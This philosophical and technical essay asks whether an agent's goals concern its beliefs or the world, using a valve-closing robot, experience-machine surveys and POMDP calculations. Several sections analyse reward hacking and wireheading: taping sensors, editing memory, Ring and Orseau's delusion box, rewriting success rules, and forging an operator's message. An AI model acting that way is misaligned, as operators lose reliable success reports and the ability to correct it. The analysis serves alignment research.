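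Franklin's calculator example helps with the version about designs. When someone enters 2 + 2, the wiring explains why the display shows 4. But a full explanation also has to mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because the designers arranged the wiring to follow the laws of arithmetic. If the calculator gives a wrong answer, the wiring alone explains it. Working and broken calculators both produce their answers entirely through their wiring, but only the working one is useful for arithmetic. Similarly, robots with and without a flow meter both judge by their beliefs, but the beliefs of the robot with the meter depend more closely on the valve.

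Some doubts about our access to the world do not rely on Stove's argument. Franklin exempts the ancient sceptics, who argued that no mark distinguishes true appearances from false ones. The case of the two robots with jammed sensors raises the same kind of doubt. It shows a real limit on what the robots can find out, but it does not settle what they are trying to do. Franklin also concedes that how anyone gets from what is inside the head to what is outside it is a genuine problem, and he sees difficulties in all three solutions he surveys. He objects to people who treat the problem as a proof that it has no solution.

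### Shopping lists and detectives

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the example from which philosophers developed the idea of direction of fit. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain exactly the same words. But if the list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the record says "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by rewriting it.

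Mark Platts later described the difference in terms of whether the state of mind or the world should change when the two don't match. Michael Smith replaced the "should" with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. He held that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose the person to make *p* true.

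Anscombe's example becomes a BDI program if the man decides when to go home by reading the detective's record. The list corresponds to the goal and the record to the belief base. If the detective has wrongly written "butter", the man will go home without any, but butter is still on his list. In the same way, a false belief can make the program stop pursuing a goal too early, but it doesn't change what the goal was.

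A belief-directed goal has the same direction of fit as a world-directed one, since it is also an item on the shopper's list. If the item is that the detective's record should say "butter", the shopper could satisfy it by buying butter or by bribing the detective. Direction of fit explains how a goal and a belief can differ even when a program stores them as the same sentence, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular agent's goal is belief-directed or world-directed.

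### Goals whose outcome the agent never learns

People can have goals without ever learning whether they were achieved. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would care whether our names were really on the plaque, but if somebody removed the plaque at the last minute, we might never find out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. He comes to want very strongly that she succeed, although he knows they will never meet again.

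The people in these examples still rely on beliefs when they act, for instance when they choose an engraver they think is honest, but they never form a belief about how things turned out. If a goal were about the verdict an agent eventually reaches, nothing could satisfy the desire for the stranger to succeed.

A defender could point to an earlier belief, such as the customer's confidence on launch day that the plaque is in place. Some customers may want only that confidence. But a customer who would object to a workman removing the plaque after she has gone home wants more than that.

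Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, has room for such goals. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) U(*w*),

where the sum is over possible world states *w*. The probabilities P are the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it does *a*. The utility U measures how much the agent wants each world state. The agent needs beliefs to calculate the sum, but U can depend on the plaque itself, and nothing in the formula requires the agent to learn which *w* is actual.

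Parfit used a similar case to question whether satisfying a desire always benefits the person who has it. In his case, he wants a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger does so without his knowing. He found it hard to believe that the recovery made his own life go better. He could still accept that his desire was satisfied, because whether an agent's goal has been met is a separate question from whether the agent is better off.

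### Two robots that stop at the same moment

So far a defender of the strong conclusion can accept that world-directed goals make sense and ask what difference it would make to have one. Suppose that one robot has the goal *closed* and another has the goal BEL(*closed*). Logicians usually represent belief with a system called KD45, whose name comes from its four axioms. Writing B*p* for "the agent believes *p*", they are:

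- **K:** If the agent believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q*, it believes *q*.
- **D:** The agent never believes both *p* and not-*p*.
- **4:** If B*p*, then BB*p*. The agent knows its own mind when it has a belief.
- **5:** If ¬B*p*, then B¬B*p*. It also knows its own mind when it lacks one.

Axiom 4 says that an agent that believes *p* also believes that it believes *p*. The converse follows from the other axioms. Suppose the agent doesn't believe *p*. By axiom 5 it believes that it doesn't believe *p*, and by axiom D it can't also believe that it does. So if BB*p* is true, B*p* must be true as well, which gives

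B*p* ↔ BB*p*.

The world-directed robot stops when it believes the valve is closed. The belief-directed robot stops when it believes its goal is achieved, which means when it believes that it believes the valve is closed. These two beliefs are equivalent, so the robots stop at the same moment whatever happens to them. De Boer and colleagues don't allow one belief operator inside another in GOAL, but they note that their agents can be treated as if they had both kinds of self-knowledge. In KD45, every formula with nested belief operators is equivalent to one without nesting.

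Gareth Evans made a similar observation about people in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks me whether I believe there will be a third world war, I consider the same facts I would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than searching my mind for a belief. The person answering therefore treats the question about their belief and the question about the world as the same question.

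Under KD45, an agent also can't identify any of its current beliefs as false. For example, a robot can't believe "I believe that the valve is closed, but it is open". If it did, it would believe that it believes the valve is closed. By the equivalence, it would then believe the valve is closed while also believing it is open, which would violate axiom D.

Axioms 4 and 5 may be unrealistic, because people don't always know what they believe and a program might be slow to register changes in its own memory. The two robots might then stop at slightly different times. But this would only reflect how quickly they monitor themselves, which would be an odd basis for the whole distinction.

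A better reply is that the equivalence holds only at a single moment. A robot can consistently believe that tomorrow it *will* think the valve is closed when it is really open, or that it *did* think so an hour ago. Evans's observation has the same limit. To find out whether I believed yesterday that there would be a war, I have to remember what I thought, because today's news won't settle it. So if world-directed and belief-directed agents behave differently, the difference should appear when they think about their future or past beliefs.

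### When an agent can change its own beliefs

Suppose the robot has a third option besides turning the wheel and giving up. It can write "the valve is closed" into its own memory and erase all trace of having done so. The world-directed robot predicts that editing its memory will leave the valve open, so it turns the wheel. The belief-directed robot predicts that turning the wheel and editing its memory will both leave it sure that the valve is closed, so it chooses whichever takes less effort. The theory of self-deception covers how effort and probability decide such choices.

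Both robots make this choice using their present beliefs, including beliefs about how each action would change their later beliefs. The weak conclusion is therefore true of both, but only one has a goal about its beliefs, so the weak conclusion does not imply that goals are about beliefs. Lincoln would have faced the same choice if he had been offered a drink that made him forget the pigs, giving him peace of mind without the mud. If he would have refused it, he wanted more than peace of mind.

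The test works only for an agent that predicts the valve's position separately from its own future beliefs. A CANPLAN2 agent that chooses a plan from its library doesn't have to make that separate prediction. If the plan contains an instruction to add the belief *closed*, the interpreter adds it, the achievement test succeeds, and the program ends the goal without comparing the two outcomes.

### The experience machine

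Robert Nozick described a similar choice for people in 1974. You can enter a machine that gives you any experiences you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* includes his 1989 version, in which you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you entered. You would believe that you had written a great poem, and everything you saw and heard would confirm it, but the poem wouldn't exist. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which would suggest that they want to do things, not just to believe they have done them.

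Most people do refuse Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented the scenario to 79 first-year university students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. His earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that the best explanation for this preference was status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People might be refusing to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real.

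Felipe De Brigard tested this idea by reversing the scenario. His participants had to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. As Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, describes the design, De Brigard gave 24 students each of three versions, which differed in what they were told about the life outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results:

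| Life outside the machine | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | about half |
| No description | 54% |

If most people preferred reality, large majorities should have left the machine for Monaco and for the undescribed life. De Brigard concluded that the status quo matters to people more than reality does, and in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as a possible influence. But about 13 of the 24 students in the last group gave up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about, a choice that status quo bias and risk aversion would both discourage. This is evidence against his conclusion, though curiosity might encourage the same choice, and the group is very small. In a further version that emphasised how different the outside life would be, 59% chose to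 stay.

Weijers then tried to remove status quo bias by asking participants to advise a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. About 55% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who chose it in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 16 points of this 40-point difference to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers had people choose for a stranger partly to weaken status quo bias, so that bias may account for as many as 24 of the 40 points.

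Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that somebody could value reality and still think so much extra pleasure was worth more, so Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and equally long. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. The wording and sample also differed from Weijers's in other ways, so the equal happiness may not explain the whole gap between the two studies.

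Rowland's version is the most useful for the question about beliefs, because Boris will think he is in reality whichever life he chooses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because it didn't offer the answer that the lives are equally good. But Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and reports that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. Another difficulty is that when the lives are equally happy, a person who is almost certain that only experiences matter could still choose reality in case she is wrong, since she loses nothing by doing so. Her choice would show that she was hedging, and perhaps not that she cared about reality.

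Relationships explain part of the preference for reality. Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's participants would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine. Weijers later surveyed 140 Americans online, and 42% thought it best to enter a machine that nobody else would share. The figure was 68% in another group of 101, who were asked to imagine that their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own. Weijers takes this to show that reality has much less appeal without one's family. But people who stay out of the machine to be with their actual family, rather than with convincing copies, still want something in the world that a false belief can't give them.

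A study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates pleasure from false belief. In the study, 29% of participants would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that made them feel just as good without changing how they perceived the world. Some of the difference may be because pills are more familiar than science-fiction machines. The result still fits the view that many people object to being deceived rather than to artificial pleasure.

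Many of these surveys ask what would be *best for* someone, and Parfit's stranger shows that this can differ from what the person wants. The percentages also vary a great deal with the wording, so they are a poor guide to how many people value reality or how much. But the claim that all goals are about beliefs allows no exceptions, so a defender has to explain away every participant who rejected the machine because it would deceive her. Silverstein, one of Nozick's critics, suggests that even these preferences come from a desire for pleasure, since pleasure shapes all our desires as they form. Feinberg's distinction applies here too, because a person still wants a real friend even if pleasure explains how she came to want one.

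### Calling an earlier verdict a mistake

The two robots also differ in how they describe the past. Suppose one of them finds the water on the floor an hour after recording success. If its goal was world-directed, it should change the entry from "achieved" to "failed". If its goal was to be sure at noon that the valve was closed, the entry is still correct, because the robot was sure at noon.

People usually talk about their desires as being about the world rather than about their own beliefs. Someone who wants her friend to be safe, and learns that a report of his safety was false, says "I thought he was safe, but he wasn't." She doesn't say that she had what she wanted until she heard the truth.

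A belief-directed robot that wants to remain sure also has a reason to go back to the valve, since the water has destroyed its confidence. Going back would therefore not be enough to distinguish the robots. They differ in how they classify the hour that has passed, and this can affect what they do later. Suppose both robots learn from their records which methods work. The world-directed robot counts the episode as a failure and has a reason to distrust the sensor. The belief-directed robot counts it as a success, and an efficient one, since a jammed sensor made it sure with very little work.

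A program can show this difference only if it keeps a record of its verdicts and can revise them. A GOAL agent can't, because the interpreter has already deleted the goal from the goal base, leaving nothing to reclassify.

### What a sceptic can still reply

A sceptic can object that the robot may only want its model to show a closed valve, since its behaviour in both tests depends on its beliefs. The robot that refuses to edit its memory predicts that the valve would stay open, and the robot that corrects its record acts on a new belief about the past. But this objection repeats Stove's argument with "model" in place of "concepts", since it infers what the robot is after from what the robot uses to pursue it. A harder question is why the robot's symbol *closed* stands for the position of the valve, as both tests assume, and not for something that has always accompanied a closed valve in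 the robot's experience, such as an undamaged sensor reading "closed".

Another reply adds conditions to the belief-directed goal. Perhaps the robot wants to believe that the valve is closed without having tampered with its memory, and to go on believing it however many checks it makes. A robot with this goal would turn the wheel, and it would call its earlier verdict a failure when it found the water. To match a world-directed robot in every possible case, though, the sceptic must also exclude jammed sensors, lying technicians and evidence that has vanished. Once the conditions exclude every way of being wrong, the robot can meet its goal only if the valve is closed. Even then, if the valve is closed and nobody ever believes it, only the world-directed goal is met. A woman who pays for the plaque, knowing that she will die before the launch, can get what she wants without later believing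 that she has it.

The sceptic has a stronger case about particular agents. The tests show that an agent can judge by its beliefs and still have a goal about the world, but they don't show that any given agent has one. A person may sincerely say that she would refuse the machine and be wrong about herself, as Feinberg admits. A simple BDI program may never predict its future beliefs or reconsider its past verdicts. It will then behave the same way whether we describe its goal as a closed valve or as the belief that the valve is closed. The sceptic can reasonably say that such a program's goal concerns a valve only because the programmer and the operator use the sentence "the valve is closed" to talk about one.

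## When an agent gains by deceiving itself

A robot that can tamper with its sensor or memory can make itself certain that it has succeeded when it hasn't. Whether it gains from doing so depends on what its planner rewards and how its beliefs respond to evidence. We can vary both in a standard mathematical model of planning and calculate the gain.

### Three things a planner can reward

The model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of possible world states, a set of actions and a set of observations. It also has probabilities for how each action changes the state and for which observation the agent then receives. As in belief-space planning, the agent's belief *b* gives each world state *w* a probability *b*(*w*). After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

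*b*′(*w*′) = P(*o* | *w*′, *a*) Σ P(*w*′ | *w*, *a*) *b*(*w*) / P(*o* | *a*),

where the sum is over the earlier states *w*. The sum predicts what the action will do to the world, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction in light of the observation.

A designer can attach the reward to any of three things, which correspond to the three kinds of goal:

- **Observations.** The agent earns R(*o*) for receiving *o*, whatever produced it.
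- **Beliefs.** The agent earns *ρ*(*b*) for having the belief *b*.
- **World states.** The agent earns R(*w*) when the world is in state *w*. It can't see *w*, so it plans with the average Σ *b*(*w*)R(*w*).

In an ordinary POMDP, rewards depend on states and actions. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, added rewards that depend on beliefs, because the goal of some tasks is to know something. For example, an agent can learn where a hidden object is without seeing it, by searching every location but one and not finding it. The researchers acknowledge the objection that information is always a means to something else, but reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance.

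Rewards on beliefs differ mathematically from rewards on world states, although a defender of the strong conclusion might call them the same because both are calculated using *b*. As *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains, an ordinary POMDP reward has to be linear in the belief, while *ρ* can be any function of it. With a linear reward, raising the probability of a closed valve from 0.4 to 0.5 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.9 to 1. With a threshold of 0.95, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.9 adds nothing, and raising it from 0.94 to 0.96 adds the entire reward.

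Some planners use threshold rewards. In one example from *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021), the agent receives a reward whenever it assigns a probability above a set level to any one possible location of a visitor. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) treats planning with belief rewards as the same problem as belief-space planning, the method used for the PR2 robot's threshold goals.

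### Turning the wheel or taping the sensor

Suppose the probability that the valve is already closed is 0.1. The robot has two possible actions. *Close* turns the wheel, which shuts an open valve with probability 0.8. *Tape* covers the sensor so that it always reads "closed", but doesn't affect the valve. The robot then takes three readings. Without the tape, the readings are independent and each is correct with probability 0.9. The table shows the probability that the robot has met its goal after the third reading.

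| Goal | *Close* | *Tape* |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is closed | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Most readings say "closed" | 0.802 | 1 |
| Belief of at least 0.95 that the valve is closed, with sound updating | 0.802 | 0 |
| The same belief, with updating that ignores the tape | 0.802 | 1 |

The robot whose goal is a closed valve turns the wheel. Turning it gives a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 chance that the valve will be closed, while using tape would leave that chance at 0.10.

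If the goal is about readings, the robot does better with tape. At least two of three readings will be "closed" with probability 0.972 if the valve is closed and 0.028 if it is open. Turning the wheel therefore succeeds with probability 0.82 × 0.972 + 0.18 × 0.028 = 0.802, while the tape makes success certain. The robot can use the tape and still know that the valve is probably open, because its goal doesn't depend on the valve, so it doesn't deceive itself in the ordinary sense.

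The belief-directed robot's choice depends on how it updates. After *Close*, its belief is 0.82. Two "closed" readings out of three raise this to 0.976, while one out of three lowers it to 0.34, so the robot reaches 0.95 in exactly the cases where most readings are "closed". After *Tape*, a robot that updates soundly takes into account that the taped sensor reads "closed" whatever the valve's position. The readings are therefore not evidence about the valve, and the robot's belief stays at 0.10.

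Now suppose the part of the program that updates beliefs ignores the tape. It treats each "closed" reading as evidence from a sensor that is right 90% of the time, so each reading multiplies by nine the odds that the valve is closed. Three readings turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. If the planner can predict this, taping the sensor is a certain way to reach the goal.

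Effort doesn't give the world-directed robot a reason to use tape. If a closed valve is worth 1 and the effort penalty for turning the wheel is more than 0.72, the robot should leave the valve alone, but it gains nothing by taping the sensor. But the belief-directed robot that can write to its own memory can store a probability of exactly 1, which Bayes' rule will never lower, however many "open" readings it gets. Since *Close* succeeds only with probability 0.802, this robot should prefer to edit its memory even if the effort penalty for that is up to 0.198 higher than for turning the wheel.

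### Why sound updating protects an agent

The tape fails in the third row because an agent that updates soundly can't expect any action to make it more confident than that action justifies. Let *p* be the statement that the valve is closed. If the agent performs action *a* and later receives observations *o*, its new belief in *p* should be P(*p* | *a*, *o*). Before it acts, the average of this belief over everything it might observe is

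E[*b*′(*p*) | *a*] = Σ P(*o* | *a*) P(*p* | *a*, *o*) = Σ P(*p*, *o* | *a*) = P(*p* | *a*).

Each term of the first sum is the probability that the agent receives *o* and *p* is true, and adding these over all possible observations gives the probability of *p*. So the expected later belief equals the probability that the action leads to *p*. It is 0.82 after *Close*, with some readings raising the belief and others lowering it, and 0.10 after *Tape*. Tampering with the readings can raise the expected belief only if it also helps to close the valve.

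This limits how often the agent can reach a threshold *θ*. If it reaches *θ* with probability *x*, those cases alone contribute at least *θx* to the average belief, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

P(*b*′(*p*) ≥ *θ* | *a*) ≤ P(*p* | *a*) / *θ*.

With a threshold of 0.95, a robot that leaves the valve alone has at most a 10.5% chance of becoming sure that it is closed. In the example, the chance is 7.4%, because all three readings must be "closed". Taping the sensor reduces this chance to zero, so a belief-directed robot that updates soundly does worse by taping the sensor than by doing nothing. If the robot chooses *Close*, its chance of becoming sure is at most 86.3%, and in the example it is 80.2%.

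As with any threshold goal, at most 1 − *θ* of the robot's "achieved" verdicts are false if its model is correct. In the example this limit is 5%, but only about 0.6% of the verdicts after *Close* are false, because most of them come after three "closed" readings.

Sound updating removes the reason to tape the sensor, but it doesn't turn a belief-directed goal into a world-directed one. Suppose the robot could force the wheel with a wrench, which shuts an open valve nine times out of ten but breaks the sensor. The valve would then be closed with probability 0.91, so the world-directed robot would use the wrench. The belief-directed robot wouldn't, because without sensor readings its belief would stay at 0.91, below the 0.95 it needs. It would accept a greater chance that the valve is open to keep a chance of reaching 0.95.

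A reward for certainty in general can separate the two even further. Araya-López and colleagues give the example of negative entropy, which measures how far a belief is from complete uncertainty. With two possible states, it runs from 0 when they are equally likely to 1 when the agent is certain of either. In the valve example, a robot with this reward expects about 0.92 if it leaves the valve alone and takes the three readings, and 0.90 if it turns the wheel first. It leaves the valve alone because it is already fairly sure that the valve is open. It wouldn't use the tape either, since that would leave it with 0.53.

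The identity also means that, for rewards on states, looking at a sensor can't change the expected value of the average Σ *b*(*w*)R(*w*), because that average is linear in the belief. Becoming sure has no value in itself to an agent with such a reward, so it has a reason to look only if what it sees could affect a later choice, such as whether to turn the wheel again.

### How the protection fails

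All these results require the agent to correctly model how its actions affect the world and its observations. If the model is wrong, the identity still holds for the agent's own predictions, but the beliefs it ends up with may be much higher or lower on average than it predicted.

Some false models give an agent no reason to deceive itself. Suppose the robot doesn't know that the tape affects the sensor, either when it plans or when it updates. It then predicts that taping the sensor would give it the same 7.4% chance as doing nothing, so it turns the wheel. If it taped the sensor by accident, three false readings would convince it, but it wouldn't have planned this. The planned self-deception in the last row of the table requires a planner that accounts for the tape's effect on the readings and an updating program that doesn't.

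An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need to predict anything. If it receives a reward each time its belief reaches 0.95, and it doesn't account for the tape when updating that belief, it will receive the reward whenever it happens to tape the sensor. It can then learn to repeat the action without representing why it works.

Forgetting can have the same effect as bad updating. Suppose the robot tapes the sensor and then erases its memory of which action it took. It then assumes that it behaves like other robots of its type, which turn the wheel 99 times out of 100 and use tape once. Using Bayes' rule, it reaches a probability of 0.985 after three "closed" readings. The calculation is correct for a robot that turns the wheel that often, but this one would tape the sensor every time, knowing that it would forget. The identity protects an agent only if its later belief takes account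 of the action it performed.

### The delusion box

In these examples the designer has to decide in advance how the robot can tamper with its sensor. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered an agent that can tamper with its observations in any way it chooses. A *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's inputs. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to the world's output before it reaches the agent. The simplest program leaves the output unchanged.

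Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal rational agent. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it exactly, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do with unlimited computing power. They compared four versions that differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

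| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that arrives as part of its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
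| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent compares two expected values. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, that it expects without using the box. If it tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least *P*, because it receives 1 whenever the box exists. If it doesn't, it expects *r̄* in a world with the box. Ring and Orseau generously assume that it would receive the full reward of 1 in a world without one. Its expected reward is then at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), so using the box is better once

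*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If honest work takes ten steps and the box might produce the right observations in three, the box is worth trying as soon as the probability that it works exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

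The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations it couldn't predict. It already knows the program it sends to the box, so it can't use the box's output to learn about the rest of the world. Its utility depends on its beliefs, as the prediction-seeking agent's does, but the two agents treat the box in opposite ways. So a goal about beliefs gives an agent a reason to tamper with its observations only if tampering makes the beliefs it rewards easier to get.

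None of these agents has to believe anything false. The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to alter only its reward and keep learning about the world from its other observations. The prediction-seeking agent correctly predicts a sequence that it produced itself. "Delusion" describes how the agents' observations relate to the world, which the agents may understand perfectly.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and they *expect* the learning version to behave similarly. For the other agents, they assume the agent has explored enough to make *P* as high as the argument requires. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also points out that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

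An agent that uses the box might still care about the outside world. Ring and Orseau also discuss agents whose program the environment can alter. They argue that in one special case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. The box already gives the agent all the reward it can get, so it only has to avoid losing that supply.

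### Utility computed from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, responded to Ring and Orseau with an example about his dogs. The dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of the house, which he built from past observations. A delusion would prevent him from knowing how they were, so he has a reason to avoid one.

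Hibbard's proposal is that an agent should compute its utility in two steps. It first learns a model *q* of its environment, choosing the program that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, with a preference for simpler programs. It then calculates

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*),

where each *z* is a sequence of internal states that the model could have gone through. This is the POMDP's average over states, with a model that the agent has learned for itself. Because nobody knows in advance what the model will look like, the designer has to describe the relevant part of the world and rely on the agent to find it in the model.

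Hibbard shows how this works in a small world with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The variable *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true, but 1% of the time the result is reversed. The agent normally observes *s* and *v*, and never *r*. At each step it guesses the value of *r* and earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses.

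The agent can learn that *r* exists because its two observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so a seven-step cycle requires a third. If the agent turns on the switch for a few steps and then turns it off, the cycle usually continues as if the switch had stayed off. The agent can therefore learn that something outside its observations stores the current position in the cycle.

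Hibbard's Proposition 3 states that this agent, once it has learned the model, won't use the switch. If it thinks *r* is true with probability *P*, its best guess is correct with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger, so it does best when it can estimate *r* accurately. With the switch off, it can always guess correctly, since *r* is the value of *s* that it saw one step earlier. With the switch on, it must work forward from its last real observation, and the 1% reversals accumulate. Under the model's rules, its guesses would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps and no better than a coin toss after 700. The model predicts this loss, so the agent leaves the switch off.

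In a second example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, so an agent that keeps observing it can score 0.875 on average. If the agent uses the switch to fix its observation, its average falls to 0.5. The agent can distinguish the variable from the observation because the observation returns to its earlier value when the agent turns the switch off.

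Both examples reward correct guesses. Araya-López and colleagues describe the same method for medical diagnosis, where a designer can reward the agent if its final diagnosis is right. A correct guess requires information, so the agent has a reason to keep its sensors working. The valve robot, by contrast, avoids the tape because the tape won't close the valve, and it would choose *Close* over *Tape* even if it never took another reading. Hibbard explains his result by saying that agents with model-based utility need accurate estimates to maximise it, but this is true only when the estimates help them choose better actions.

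Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything, so further observations would add nothing to its utility. It would have no reason to use the switch or to avoid it. It would still know the true state of the world, as long as its model was accurate.

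Hibbard also stresses that the agent needs a good model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of a person who models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard uses the example to argue that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems than self-delusion. But a bad model can also cause self-delusion, as it does for the robot whose updating ignores the tape. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he suggests that the agent could use the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent while it learns its model, then switch to its permanent one. It would then have a reason to avoid the delusion box during training as well.

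### Judging plans by present standards

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write out the difference between an agent that wants reward and one that wants a state of the world. If B is the agent's belief distribution, *a* an action, *w* the resulting state and *r* the reward it receives there, the two agents maximise

- V_reward(*a*) = Σ B(*w* | *a*) B(*r* | *w*) *r*
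- V_utility(*a*) = Σ B(*w* | *a*) *u*(*w*)

The reward agent evaluates each state by the signal it will receive there, so it has a reason to choose a state in which its sensor always reports full reward. People call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their brains and neglected to eat. The second formula, which is the expected utility formula from decision theory, doesn't include the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people offered Nozick's experience machine, which the reward agent would enter and the utility agent wouldn't.

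The second formula is easy to confuse with a third quantity. An agent could predict what its *later* self will believe and choose the action that will make its later self most satisfied:

Σ P(*o* | *a*) Σ *b*′(*w*) *u*(*w*),

where *b*′ is the belief it will have after observing *o*. If its updating is sound, the expected later belief is P(*w* | *a*), so this gives the same answer as V_utility. If its updating ignores the tape, the answers differ. By its present standards *Tape* is worth 0.10, the probability that the valve is closed. But it predicts that its later self will put the value at 0.988, compared with an average of 0.82 after *Close*. An agent that maximises its later self's estimate will tape the sensor, while one that uses its present predictions won't.

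The same distinction applies to the rule that turns evidence into a verdict. Suppose a separate program on the robot inspects the readings and outputs 1 for success. An agent that maximises the program's output will rewrite the program to output 1 every time, if it can. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described an alternative he called an *observation-utility maximiser*, which scores possible futures directly with its present rule. When this agent considers rewriting the rule, it scores the resulting future with the existing rule and finds no advantage in the change.

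Judging futures by its present rule doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the readings. If the rule is that most readings must be "closed", a future in which the sensor is taped to read "closed" satisfies it. The agent also needs a rule about the valve itself.

| What the agent maximises | Does it gain by rewriting the rule? | Does it gain by taping the sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted output of the rule | Yes | Yes, if the rule looks only at readings |
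| Its present rule, applied to future readings | No | Yes |
| Its present rule, applied to future world states | No | No |

A rule that also looks at the agent's actions could deny credit to any history that includes *Tape*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable rule always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the rule can reward the agent only for following that policy. But a designer who could write out that policy could program it into the agent. The useful rules recognise success however the agent achieves it, and they are harder to protect from false observations.

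Hibbard proves a related result, Proposition 4, which states that an agent able to rewrite itself won't change its utility function, because it evaluates the change with its current one. He assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The result doesn't depend on what the utility function is about, so an agent with a bad goal would keep it too.

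*Value learners & wireheading* describes another of Dewey's agents, which is unsure of its utility function and learns about it from evidence. This agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility that it would have *in that future*, which can give it a reason to change the evidence. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that its operator wants an open valve closed and 30% sure that she wants it left open. If it closes the valve, it expects a score of 0.7. But it could forge a message from her that says "leave it open". If its later self would trust the message completely, leaving the valve open would score 1 by its later beliefs, but only 0.3 by its present ones.

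Sound updating would remove the temptation here too. The robot knows that it wrote the message, so the message should leave its belief about the operator at 70%. Everitt and Hutter use a version of the same identity and illustrate it with a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it contains milk, although seeing milk should. Looking inside while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes would break this rule.

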